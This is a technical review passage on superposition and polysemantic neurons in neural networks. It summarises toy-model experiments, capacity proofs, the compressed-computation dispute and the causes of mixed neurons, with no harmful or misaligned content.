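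| p | Extra feature dropped if v is below | Extra feature gets the dimension if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4/7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 198 |

When p is above 4/7, sharing is never best. At each boundary, the losses of two codes cross, so the best code changes abruptly. The calculation fixes the length of each stored feature's direction at 1, but a trained network can also adjust these lengths.

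Elhage and colleagues found similar regions for three features in two dimensions. Two features could share one dimension while the third had its own, so an important extra feature could avoid sharing without the network dropping any feature. Their calculation for this case did not consider arranging all three features in a triangle.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind replicated these experiments and described a further outcome in a comment published with the paper. He solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the biases, and found a "confused feature" regime in which both weights are about 0.71 and have the same sign. When the features are dense and both are important, both of the network's outputs are the average of the two features.

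This result depends partly on leaving out the biases. If both features are always active and equally important, the confused code, which outputs their average for both, has a loss of 1/12. Dropping one feature gives a loss of 1/3 without a bias, but also 1/12 if a bias supplies that feature's mean. Much of the confused code's advantage therefore comes from the features having a positive mean.

McGrath also found that the loss can have two separate minima, and that sometimes a much smaller range of starting weights leads to the better one. A phase diagram of trained networks can therefore differ from a phase diagram of the best possible networks.

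### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are identical, one might expect them to receive equal shares of the space. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress 400 identical features into 30 dimensions and measured the capacity of each feature, its share of a dimension. The capacities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each | Overlaps |
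|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Positive and negative |

A square antiprism resembles a cube with one face twisted by 45°. In each shape, the capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. A network with 30 dimensions can contain many such shapes, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others.

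These separate subspaces also explain why some familiar shapes were missing from the list. Five points spread over a sphere can form a triangular bipyramid, which gives the features an average capacity of 3/5. In the networks, however, individual features had capacities of 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the opposite pair, because the two parts of the bipyramid are at right angles and their features do not interfere with each other.

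The average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. This may be because opposite pairs are the densest arrangement in which a single active feature causes no interference after the ReLU. By a standard result in geometry, a space of D dimensions can hold at most 2D directions without positive overlaps, and only D opposite pairs at right angles reach that number. Pentagons and antiprisms are denser but have positive overlaps.

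With 30 dimensions, pairs can represent only 60 of the 400 features, so the network drops the other 340, which are just as important.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were at least partly specific to their model. Two of these researchers later found that the shapes became cleaner when more features competed for space and when training lasted longer.

When features are less uniform, the shape they form first distorts and then changes to a different one. With five features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement was a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so the researchers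 trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

### From directions to neurons

No nonlinearity acts on the compressed vector h, so its axes are arbitrary and these shapes do not determine what individual neurons respond to. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on each of the D compressed numbers.

With ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when p was at least 0.5. When p was between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons each represented one important feature, while the other two jointly represented three more. At p = 0.12, only one neuron remained monosemantic, and below about 0.08 none did. In the sparsest networks, each feature activated a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

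For each of these results, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. They noted that a weakness of this version is that the task does not need the extra ReLU. If the hidden neurons have biases, the network learns to keep those neurons positive, where the ReLU does nothing, so the researchers had to remove the biases to see the effect.

### Layers that use all their capacity

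Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities in a layer can add up to D only if the represented features divide into blocks at right angles to one another. They also showed that, within a block, each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction.

The proof extends the earlier argument that the total cannot exceed D. If the total is D, each represented feature's list of overlaps, gᵢ, must point along the projection of axis i onto the subspace containing all these lists. So gᵢ equals column i of the projection matrix P times a number μᵢ, and the overlap between features i and j is μᵢPᵢⱼ.

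Starting from feature j instead gives μⱼPᵢⱼ for the same overlap, because P is symmetric. If μᵢ and μⱼ differ, the overlap must be zero, so the two features are at right angles. Features with the same multiplier μ form one block, or several blocks of the same scale. A feature's capacity is Pᵢᵢ, which is its squared length, μPᵢᵢ, divided by μ. The capacities in each block add up to the number of dimensions the block occupies, which must be a whole number.

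For example, six features in three dimensions can form three blocks of two, with an opposite pair along each axis. They can also form one block of six, along the six diagonals that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 faces. The squared overlap between any two of these diagonals is 1/5, so each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 5 × 1/5) = 1/2, the same as in the pairs.

If the six features form three blocks of two, the layer can be rotated so that each neuron responds to only two of them. With one block of six, each neuron responds to at least four features under any rotation. This is because a neuron responds to every feature except those whose directions lie in the plane perpendicular to its axis, and no plane contains more than two of the six directions.

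In the quadratic model, both arrangements have the same loss, which depends only on the lengths and capacities. When features are sparse, the autoencoder has a lower loss with pairs, because a single active feature causes no error in that arrangement. The six diagonals always include some positive overlaps, whichever way each direction points.

When features differ in importance, the quadratic model usually has one large block. In an earlier example, the best capacities were 0.74 for one feature and 0.45 for each of the other five. The capacities in a block must add up to a whole number, and no smaller group of these six does, so all six features must be in the same block.

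A large block allows any division of capacity among its features, but that division fixes the relative lengths of their directions. This does not hurt the quadratic model's performance, because its best squared lengths are proportional to capacity anyway. Small blocks can be scaled separately, which Scherlis and colleagues suggest helps the autoencoder. To reconstruct a feature at full strength, the autoencoder needs a direction of length close to 1, even if the feature has a capacity of only half a dimension.

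### Changing the activation function

Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations. GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. In their own model, they used the same function in the target as in the neurons, so the network was always trained to compute a sum of functions that its neurons could apply. They gave one of six features a different importance from the rest and measured its capacity in networks with three and five dimensions.

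For all three functions and both widths, the diagrams for their own summed-output model had the same general form as the one in the previous section, with a jump from 0 to 1 for fairly dense features and a gradual rise for sparse ones. The autoencoder's diagrams also showed all three outcomes and depended strongly on sparsity.

The models differed mainly in the region of sharing. Capacity rose steadily through this region in the summed-output model, but stayed close to 1/2 over a large part of it in the autoencoder, as one would expect if the feature belonged to an opposite pair. The autoencoder's region of sharing was also wider, and its exact shape depended on the activation function.

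With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen in the autoencoder with five dimensions, or in the summed-output model with three or five dimensions.

In three dimensions, the important feature may stay in a pair because giving it its own dimension would leave only two for the other five features. The network would then have to drop one of them or use an arrangement such as a pentagon. Either option causes errors even when only one feature is active, so these errors are proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active. A pair causes errors only when both members are active, so its errors are proportional to p². The pair can therefore be better until the feature's importance is on the order of 1/p.

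In five dimensions, the important feature can have its own dimension with almost no drawback, because the other five features fit into the remaining four. Two of them share a dimension, and the other three have one each.

This comparison does not separate the effect of the output from the effect of the task. The autoencoder has to reconstruct six values, while the other network predicts a single sum, in which errors in different features can partly cancel.

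### Features that occur together

The experiments so far used independent features. Elhage and colleagues also created sets of features that were always active together but varied independently in strength. The networks placed the features in a set at right angles if there was room. Otherwise, they placed them side by side, so that interference between them was positive. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions, which allows a ReLU to separate them without error.

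When a small model represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions for features within each set were nearly orthogonal, though they overlapped with those of the other set. Inputs that activated only one set therefore caused little interference.

When space was tighter, features in a correlated set could merge. For three correlated pairs in a plane, all six features stayed separate when p was below about 0.05. As p increased, first one pair, then two, then all three merged, each into a single direction that represented the sum of its two features. In the densest case, the network learned the same solution as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

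Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features arranged in a cycle, with neighbouring features correlated like adjacent months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder placed the features in a circle, as PCA does. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, an arrangement that needs at least six dimensions for 12 features. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

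The circle can work because other active features contribute to each feature's reading. If the 12 features' values varied only within a plane, two dimensions could reconstruct them exactly. In an evenly spaced circle, each feature would have a capacity of 1/6, so its own value would contribute one sixth of its reading and the other features would contribute the rest. Capacity therefore doesn't equal the fraction of variance a linear readout explains here, although it does when features are uncorrelated.

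This result differs from that of Elhage and colleagues because the features were correlated in a different way. In Elhage and colleagues' data, paired features switched on together but had independent strengths, so merging them lost information about how the two differed. In Prieto and colleagues' data, a few shared patterns accounted for much more of the variation.

The same effect appeared in word-list networks trained on 10,000 common words from Wikipedia. The names of the Beatles had R² values above 0.5 on real passages but close to zero when tested alone. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction for 81% of passages containing "Beatles". A negative bias and a ReLU prevented many false readings in similar passages without the word.

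Related words formed clear clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a ReLU to filter out interference, the feature directions need lengths close to 1, so their total squared length is about the number of represented features. A PCA solution needs a total of only D, the number of dimensions in the layer, so weight decay penalizes it less.

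The same network represented different words in different ways. With 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, using a threshold of 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. As the layer became wider, the representations of the months became nearly orthogonal before those of the Roman numerals did.

Correlated inputs also make the arrangement more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between six classes in two dimensions across ten training runs. The average correlation between runs was 0.18 when inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when inputs were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when the input correlations covered all the classes. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Retraining a network may therefore not change which features its polysemantic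 neurons mix.

A circle in the activations does not necessarily indicate superposition. Prieto and colleagues found circles in a network that learned addition on a clock face, although its inputs were uncorrelated. The network represented the sine and cosine of an angle because the calculation required them. The sine and cosine are two features in two dimensions, even if a researcher who treats each number as a feature sees many features arranged in a circle.

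### How far the shapes generalize

Several researchers independently replicated the basic experiments of Elhage and colleagues, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the shapes. The shapes may still depend on network size. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained similar autoencoders on up to 8,192 identical features, with separate matrices for compression and reconstruction. As the networks grew, the interference on each output came closer to Gaussian noise, and individual overlaps no longer mattered.

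Three numbers were then enough to predict the loss: the strength of each feature's own reading, the bias and the size of the interference. Cowsik and colleagues built an artificial set of weights with the smallest possible interference of this kind and optimized the other two numbers. These weights formed a regular pattern resembling a Persian rug, while the trained networks' weights looked random, but their losses closely matched.

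The artificial weights are not always the best. If there are twice as many features as dimensions and p is small, the minimum Gaussian interference has a variance of about p/3. Errors on active features alone then add about p²/3 per feature to the loss, while arranging features in opposite pairs gives a loss of only p²/6 per feature. Training a large network may therefore fail to find the better arrangement even when the features are identical and independent.

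Borobia and colleagues compared L² and L⁴ losses and found that the choice of loss matters too. Exact results are still limited to special cases. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the squared reconstruction error for power activation functions, but the bounds are tight only for very sparse features.

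The basic experiments generate new data throughout training, so the network never sees the same examples often enough to memorize them. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) note that this setup leaves out overfitting, where a network fits its particular training examples. A network trained on a limited dataset might use some of its capacity to store individual examples instead of general features.

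## Whether training finds ways to compute more functions than there are neurons

The constructions for computing ANDs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Autoencoders cannot show this either, because they only have to return their inputs. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on tasks that would need more neurons than the networks have if each neuron served only one function.

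### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every input feature. Active features took values between −1 and 1, and the network had a ReLU on both its hidden neurons and its outputs:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

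The researchers then gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none share neurons. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before. When the features were always active, every neuron served one feature, and still did at p = 0.3. At p = 0.1, a few neurons began to respond slightly to other features. At p = 0.03, a few heavily mixed neurons handled low-importance features, and at p = 0.001 every neuron was heavily mixed.

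At intermediate sparsities, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those activations would think the neuron was monosemantic.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how shared neurons avoided large errors in one network with only a little sharing. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), so that it responds to positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. The first output multiplies the neuron's activation by 1/2 and the second by 2. If only x₂ is active, at −1, the outputs are 0.25 and 1, which is nearly right. If only x₁ is active, at 1, the outputs are 1 and 4, although the second should be 0.

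Another neuron corrects this error. It also responds to positive values of x₁ and has a large negative weight to the second output. The correction can be stronger than necessary because the output's ReLU turns a negative total into zero. It causes an error only when both features are active, which is rare if they are sparse.

This experiment shows that training can find shared computation, but the sharing mostly affects features that matter little. The top 20 features here account for about 99% of the total importance. A harder test is to make all the features equally important.

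### One hundred ReLUs from 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set such a task while testing a method for splitting a network's weights into components. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. A fixed random matrix mapped the features to a vector of 1,000 numbers. The neurons took this vector as input and added their results to it, an arrangement called a residual connection, and the transpose of the matrix then mapped the sum to the outputs. The residual connection carried the xᵢ part of each output past the neurons, so the neurons seemed to be needed only for the 100 ReLUs.

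The obvious solution without sharing neurons is to give 50 of the 100 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, because its ReLU is zero for negative values and has an average square of 1/3 for positive ones. Averaged over all features, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The trained network had a lower loss than this, and it spread each feature's computation over several neurons, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues described it that way, but they called it "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition". They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but could not settle the question.

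### A hidden term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, and because of this interference the residual connection supplies x − Mx instead of x, where the entries of the matrix M are the overlaps with their signs reversed. To reach the target x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to produce

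ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes the inputs together, and nobody had meant to include it in the task.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network with 50 neurons directly on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. To test whether the mixing term only helps training find a solution that would also work without it, they continued training a network that had been trained with mixing, now on the clean target. Its loss went straight back to the baseline. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03, then rose.

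The earlier lower bound on the squared error of linear readouts also explains why sharing neurons between features cannot lower the squared error on the clean task when features are very sparse. If each of the 100 features is active alone with a value of 1, the outputs form a 100 × 100 matrix of rank at most 50, while the target is the identity matrix. The total squared error is therefore at least 100 − 50 = 50, which a network already achieves if it handles 50 features perfectly.

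With mixing, the matrix to approximate is I + M, which stretches some directions more than others. A network can keep the 50 directions that I + M stretches most and lose less than half of the total. Bhagat and colleagues found that their trained neurons read and wrote mostly within that 50-dimensional subspace. Larger mixing also requires nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which may be why increasing the mixing eventually stops helping.

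The bound does not apply to the absolute-value network, whose outputs also pass through a ReLU that removes negative interference. This probably explains why Elhage and colleagues saw shared neurons with the same loss.

The experiments of Bhagat and colleagues have some gaps. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs, with no seeds or error bars reported. The baseline of 0.083 is correct only for the clean task, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the baseline with mixing. They built weights from M alone that beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network, so they explained the mechanism only partly. Their main finding is better supported, because the limit on rank holds for any weights and a later experiment with ten seeds confirmed it.

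The network with mixing did share its neurons. It responded similarly to all 100 features, with groups of neurons producing about 70% of the correct response. But the sharing lowered the loss only because the target contained a linear term. Beating a baseline is therefore not enough to show that a network shares neurons to compute extra nonlinear functions. Researchers also have to check whether anything else in the task could make sharing lower the loss.

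### Changing the penalty on large errors

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both papers in this dispute, then helped find a change that does produce sharing on the clean task. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained 50 neurons to output the ReLU of 100 features, with p = 0.02. Under squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised each error to the fourth power instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

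One measure of how evenly the error was spread is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest share it equally. It was 0.999 for squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Across ten seeds, the ratio varied by at most 0.003.

The heavier penalty on large errors explains the difference. The following table gives the estimated average total error when one feature is active with a value of 1, assuming that a shared network treats all features alike and spreads the unavoidable interference evenly over the other 99 outputs.

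| Solution | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Half the features computed exactly, half ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All features computed, outputs at 50% of the correct value | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| All features computed, outputs at 82% of the correct value | 0.71 | 0.0056 |

Under squared error, sharing at best ties with ignoring half the features, so interference between active features can make it worse. Under fourth-power error, sharing gives a much lower loss, and outputs at 82% of the correct value are the best compromise between weak signals and interference. The trained networks' outputs were at about 81%. Ignoring half the features gave 28 times the loss of these networks, rather than the 90 times implied by the table. The estimate leaves out inputs with several active features and treats interference as more even than it really is.

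The table also shows that the shared solution has a higher total squared error than a network that drops half the features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare the features' errors, they measure each one only on inputs where that feature is positive, which leaves out the false signals in the outputs of inactive features.

### The learned code

In the fourth-power network, each feature had large positive weights to only 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron had large positive weights from 10 to 12 features. These weights were around 0.34, while most weights from features to neurons were slightly negative, around −0.02. When a feature is positive, it activates its own set of neurons, and the output weights identify the feature from that combination.

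To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded the activations that one feature produced in its set of neurons and moved them to another feature's set. They did this for every pair of features with sets of the same size. The second feature's output was always the largest, so the feature with the largest output is determined by which neurons are active, not by their exact activations. This intervention tests how the output weights decode one feature at a time, but not how the network handles several at once.

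The researchers also replaced the trained weights with a simpler version. It kept each feature's set of neurons but used one value for all the large weights, another for all the small ones, and a formula with a single scale factor for the output weights. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Random sets of five neurons gave almost the same loss (1.12 times) if every neuron served the same number of features and the researchers had reduced the overlaps between sets. Without that reduction, the loss was 1.67 times as high. Low loss therefore depends on keeping the overlaps small, but hardly on which neurons belong to which feature.

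The simple version does not explain everything. Neurons that served more features had smaller weights, but this accounted for only about two thirds of the variation in the large weights. The code resembles the random wiring that Hänni and colleagues proposed for ANDs, though this network computes ReLUs of continuous values and has only one layer. Errors were also evenly spread in a network ten times larger, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether that network used the same code.

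Other experiments support the same conclusion. Borobia and colleagues trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 neurons on twice as many features as neurons, and measured how many features could be active at once before recovery became unreliable. This number was zero for all 60 networks trained with squared error, whether the features were read from the network's own output or by a linear probe fitted to its neurons. One would expect this if those networks had dropped many of their features. Networks trained with the fourth power of the error did allow recovery, and their own outputs usually matched or beat the probe.

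In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) found a similar code in a small network trained to identify which inputs are active, whatever their strength. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records the members of a set by marking several positions for each one. In Gibson's network, each input activates a small set of neurons, and the network computes its outputs from the combined pattern. Gibson does not yet have a complete explanation of how the trained network works.

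### Learned circuits for ANDs

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit looked for shared codes in networks trained on logical formulas. One network had 16 on-off inputs, 16 hidden neurons and a single output. The output had to be 1 if both inputs were on in at least one of eight chosen pairs. The training data contained only the inputs and the correct answers, so the network had to discover the pairs.

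The two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights to the neurons that raised the output. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to the same six neurons. These neurons had negative biases, so each computed an approximate AND of the two inputs, and one of the six did this for four different pairs.

Sharing neurons creates false signals here too. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, but they share two neurons, which respond when both inputs are on. Another neuron, which lowers the output, also responds to this combination and cancels much of the false signal. It stays mostly inactive when inputs 3 and 11 are on, because its weights for those two have opposite signs. The absolute-value network used a similar cancellation.

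The pattern was regular enough to reveal the formula from the weights alone. Adler and colleagues matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar, ignoring signs. Once the networks had enough training data to learn their formulas well, this matching almost always recovered every pair.

This network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it was not short of neurons. To find the limit, Adler and colleagues trained networks of 16, 32 and 64 neurons on 32 inputs and gradually increased the number of ANDs, each of which now combined four inputs. At all three sizes, errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. The researchers acknowledge that these networks therefore did not really achieve superposition.

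Adler and colleagues explain the limit by counting weights. In a layer of D neurons, about half raise the output, and each of those has positive weights from about 16 of the 32 inputs, which gives about 8D positive weights. An AND of four inputs uses four of these weights in each neuron of its code, so the codes can contain about 2D neurons in total, counting a neuron once for each code it belongs to. With D ANDs, the average code can have only two neurons, and the networks began to make errors at about this point. They found no sign that training switched to another method when the codes no longer fitted.

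The limit depends on the function. Codes for ANDs of two inputs can overlap much more, and Adler and colleagues report that networks could learn many more of these, though they give no figures. Training also doesn't always produce sparse codes. *Compressed Computation* trained a small network on the AND of every pair of inputs and describes the circuits it found as dense.

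## Mixed neurons in networks with room to spare

Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on eight ANDs. Each AND could have had two neurons of its own, yet some neurons served several ANDs. Features can therefore share neurons even when the network has enough neurons to keep them separate. This mixing can come from random initialization, the way a network encodes its features, or protection against noise. Some neurons may also look mixed only because of how researchers measure them.

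### Collisions at the start of training

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, make the most precise case that mixing need not come from a shortage. They studied a version of the ReLU autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features. It has no biases and computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx). Only one feature is active at a time, always with a value of 1, so the hidden activations are simply that feature's direction wᵢ. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activations:

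L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σ_k |wᵢₖ| ]

Here wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k. The first term favours directions of length 1, and the second penalizes positive overlaps. The hidden neurons have no nonlinearity, so without the L1 penalty any rotation of the directions would give the same loss. Among directions of a given length, the penalty is smallest for those that lie along a single neuron's axis.

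Giving every feature its own neuron minimizes this loss, but so does putting two features on one neuron with weights of 1 and −1. Their overlap is negative, so the output ReLU removes it, and the L1 penalty is the same as with two separate neurons. Each feature in the pair has a capacity of only 1/2, but more capacity would not lower the loss because the two features are never active together.

The random initial weights determine which of these solutions training reaches. At the start, each feature has small weights to all D neurons. The first term of the loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. The threshold is λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²), which soon settles near |wᵢ|² divided by the sum of the feature's absolute weights. If a feature has two weights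 left, 0.8 and 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71, so the first grows and the second shrinks. After a training time of about 1/λ, each feature has one weight left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/D. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them usually loses its weight and ends up on another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU hides the overlap and both features stay. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

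N(N − 1)/2 × 1/D × 1/2 ≈ N²/(4D).

Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 mixed neurons in a network of 256 neurons, 16 at 1,024 and 4 at 4,096. The trained networks followed this trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The formula is still an estimate because it doesn't account for features that move to another neuron after a collision, and they have no proof that covers growth, interference and the penalty together.

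Few modern networks use an L1 penalty on activations, but noise may have a similar effect. A later version of the work also lists noise in the neurons as a cause of these collisions. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that training with random noise acts like adding terms to the loss that make neurons fire rarely and specialize. Anything that concentrates each feature on one neuron could lead two features to share a neuron.

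### What extra width does not cure

If a shortage of neurons is the only cause of mixing, a network with N features needs only N neurons to give each feature its own neuron. Chance collisions still occur in much wider networks. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of mixed neurons, and reducing that expected number to one takes about N²/4 neurons, which is 16,384 for 256 features and 250 billion for a million.

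By the same formula, about a quarter of the neurons are mixed when there are as many neurons as features, but only 1 in 64 are mixed when there are four times as many neurons as features. Each mixed neuron in this model also has just two features. Chance collisions therefore can't explain a wide layer in which most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

The result also depends on the data. In an online discussion of the report, one reader pointed out that features in this model never occur together, and predicted that the mixing would fall sharply if they did. Two active features sharing a neuron would then cancel, causing errors. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so they expected sharing to remain common, but they agreed that the prediction needed testing.

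The L1 penalty could keep two features on the same neuron even when they sometimes occur together. If one of them shifts slightly towards an unused neuron, the penalty rises in proportion to the shift. The errors can fall only in proportion to the square of the shift, because a shift of the opposite sign would change them by the same amount. For a small enough shift, the penalty therefore rises by more than the errors fall. Features that occur together might still sometimes avoid sharing a neuron earlier in training, before each has settled on one.

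Lawrence Chan, in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, gives a more general reason why training may fail to separate features. When features are sparse, sharing neurons adds so little to the average loss that noise in training can easily outweigh it. Chan also trained small networks to compute absolute values and ANDs, with enough neurons for a perfect solution without mixing. With many training settings, the networks got stuck at a low but nonzero loss. Much wider networks reached zero loss but still mixed their features. He reports this informally and gives no counts, but it suggests that mixing despite ample room is not limited to one autoencoder.

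### Mixing without superposition

A colliding pair of features is still in superposition, because their directions overlap and a ReLU can recover both. Chan describes three ways neurons can look mixed without superposition.

The simplest explanation is that the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. Imperfect training can leave them that way, and Chan considers this one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Correlations in the data may also lead one neuron to represent a weighted sum of two features that usually occur together, and people may not notice the connection. Image datasets, for example, can contain traces of particular cameras or editing software. The computation may also require mixtures, as in the network that multiplies x and y by squaring their sum and difference. Chan doubts that correlations or such computations explain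 the clearest cases in language models, where the concepts seem unrelated.

Features may also not be directions at all. Chan cites an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) in which researchers multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number. This changed the label from "cougar" to "fire screen" for one image and from "Shetland sheepdog" to "dishrag" for another, although scaling preserves the activations' direction and might be expected to change only how strongly the network recognizes the same object. The result may not carry over to current language models, which rescale their activations before each layer. Chan also notes that linear probes work well on many networks, as does steering, where researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. He therefore expects nonlinear codes to explain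 only a small part of what networks do.

Finally, a network might store inputs in a code that has no separate features. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,024 items its own binary number, and each neuron is on for half of the items, however unrelated they are. Mathematicians use similar constructions, in which ReLUs extract the binary digits of a number, to prove how much a small network can memorize. Chan thinks training is unlikely to find these constructions, because many need extremely large or small weights. A looser version might appear in a network that memorizes a lot of random data. Finding such a code would be evidence against superposition, but the network could still be short of space, because the code also saves neurons.

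### Spreading features to survive noise

Networks may also mix features because this protects the features from noise. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compare a layer to a noisy communication channel. Their main example is dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction r of the neurons on each pass. A code with no redundancy loses a fraction r of its information at every dropout layer, so only (1 − r)^L remains after L layers. A network that corrects the errors along the way can keep about 1 − r of the original capacity through all the layers. With 20% dropout and ten layers, about 11% survives without correction and about 80% with it.

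A network with enough neurons can add redundancy without mixing features by keeping two copies of each, but mixing can protect them better. Suppose four neurons store the values of two features, x₁ and x₂, and dropout removes two of the neurons. If each value has two copies, two of the six pairs that dropout could remove contain both copies of the same value, so that value is lost. If the neurons instead hold x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, any two of them are enough to recover both values, provided that the next layer can tell which neurons are missing. Two of these four neurons are mixed, even though there are twice as many neurons as features.

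To look for redundancy in trained networks, Marshall and Kirchner measured how a layer's variance is divided among its principal components. In a redundant code, a few components hold most of the variance. When they trained image autoencoders with more dropout, the variance became concentrated in fewer components, as expected if the networks had learned to store information redundantly.

However, this measures the redundancy of a whole layer and does not show that individual neurons became more mixed. The variance in the language model GPT-2 XL was also spread out at every depth, which suggests comparatively little redundancy by the same measure. Dropout may therefore mix neurons in some image models, but there is less reason to think that redundancy explains mixed neurons in language models.

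### Errors in counting mixed neurons

Almost any direction, or combination of neurons, can look meaningful when judged by the inputs that excite it most, which is how researchers often judge single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in the language model BERT also had coherent top examples. When Marshall and Kirchner had GPT-4 explain random directions in GPT-2 XL, the explanations did well in the layers where explanations of single neurons did poorly. One or two clear themes in a neuron's top examples are therefore weak evidence of what it represents unless random directions give a different result.

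The choice of inputs can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers seems to combine two unrelated concepts, but it may only detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared neuron activations at the chosen word for four kinds of sentence pair:

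| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | Most overlap | Second most |
| **Different word** | Third most | Least overlap |

In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, one word used in two senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. The reverse would be expected if neurons mainly represented meanings. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, this gap was 74% of the full range in the first layer and 29% in the last, so the effect of the word's form weakened with depth.

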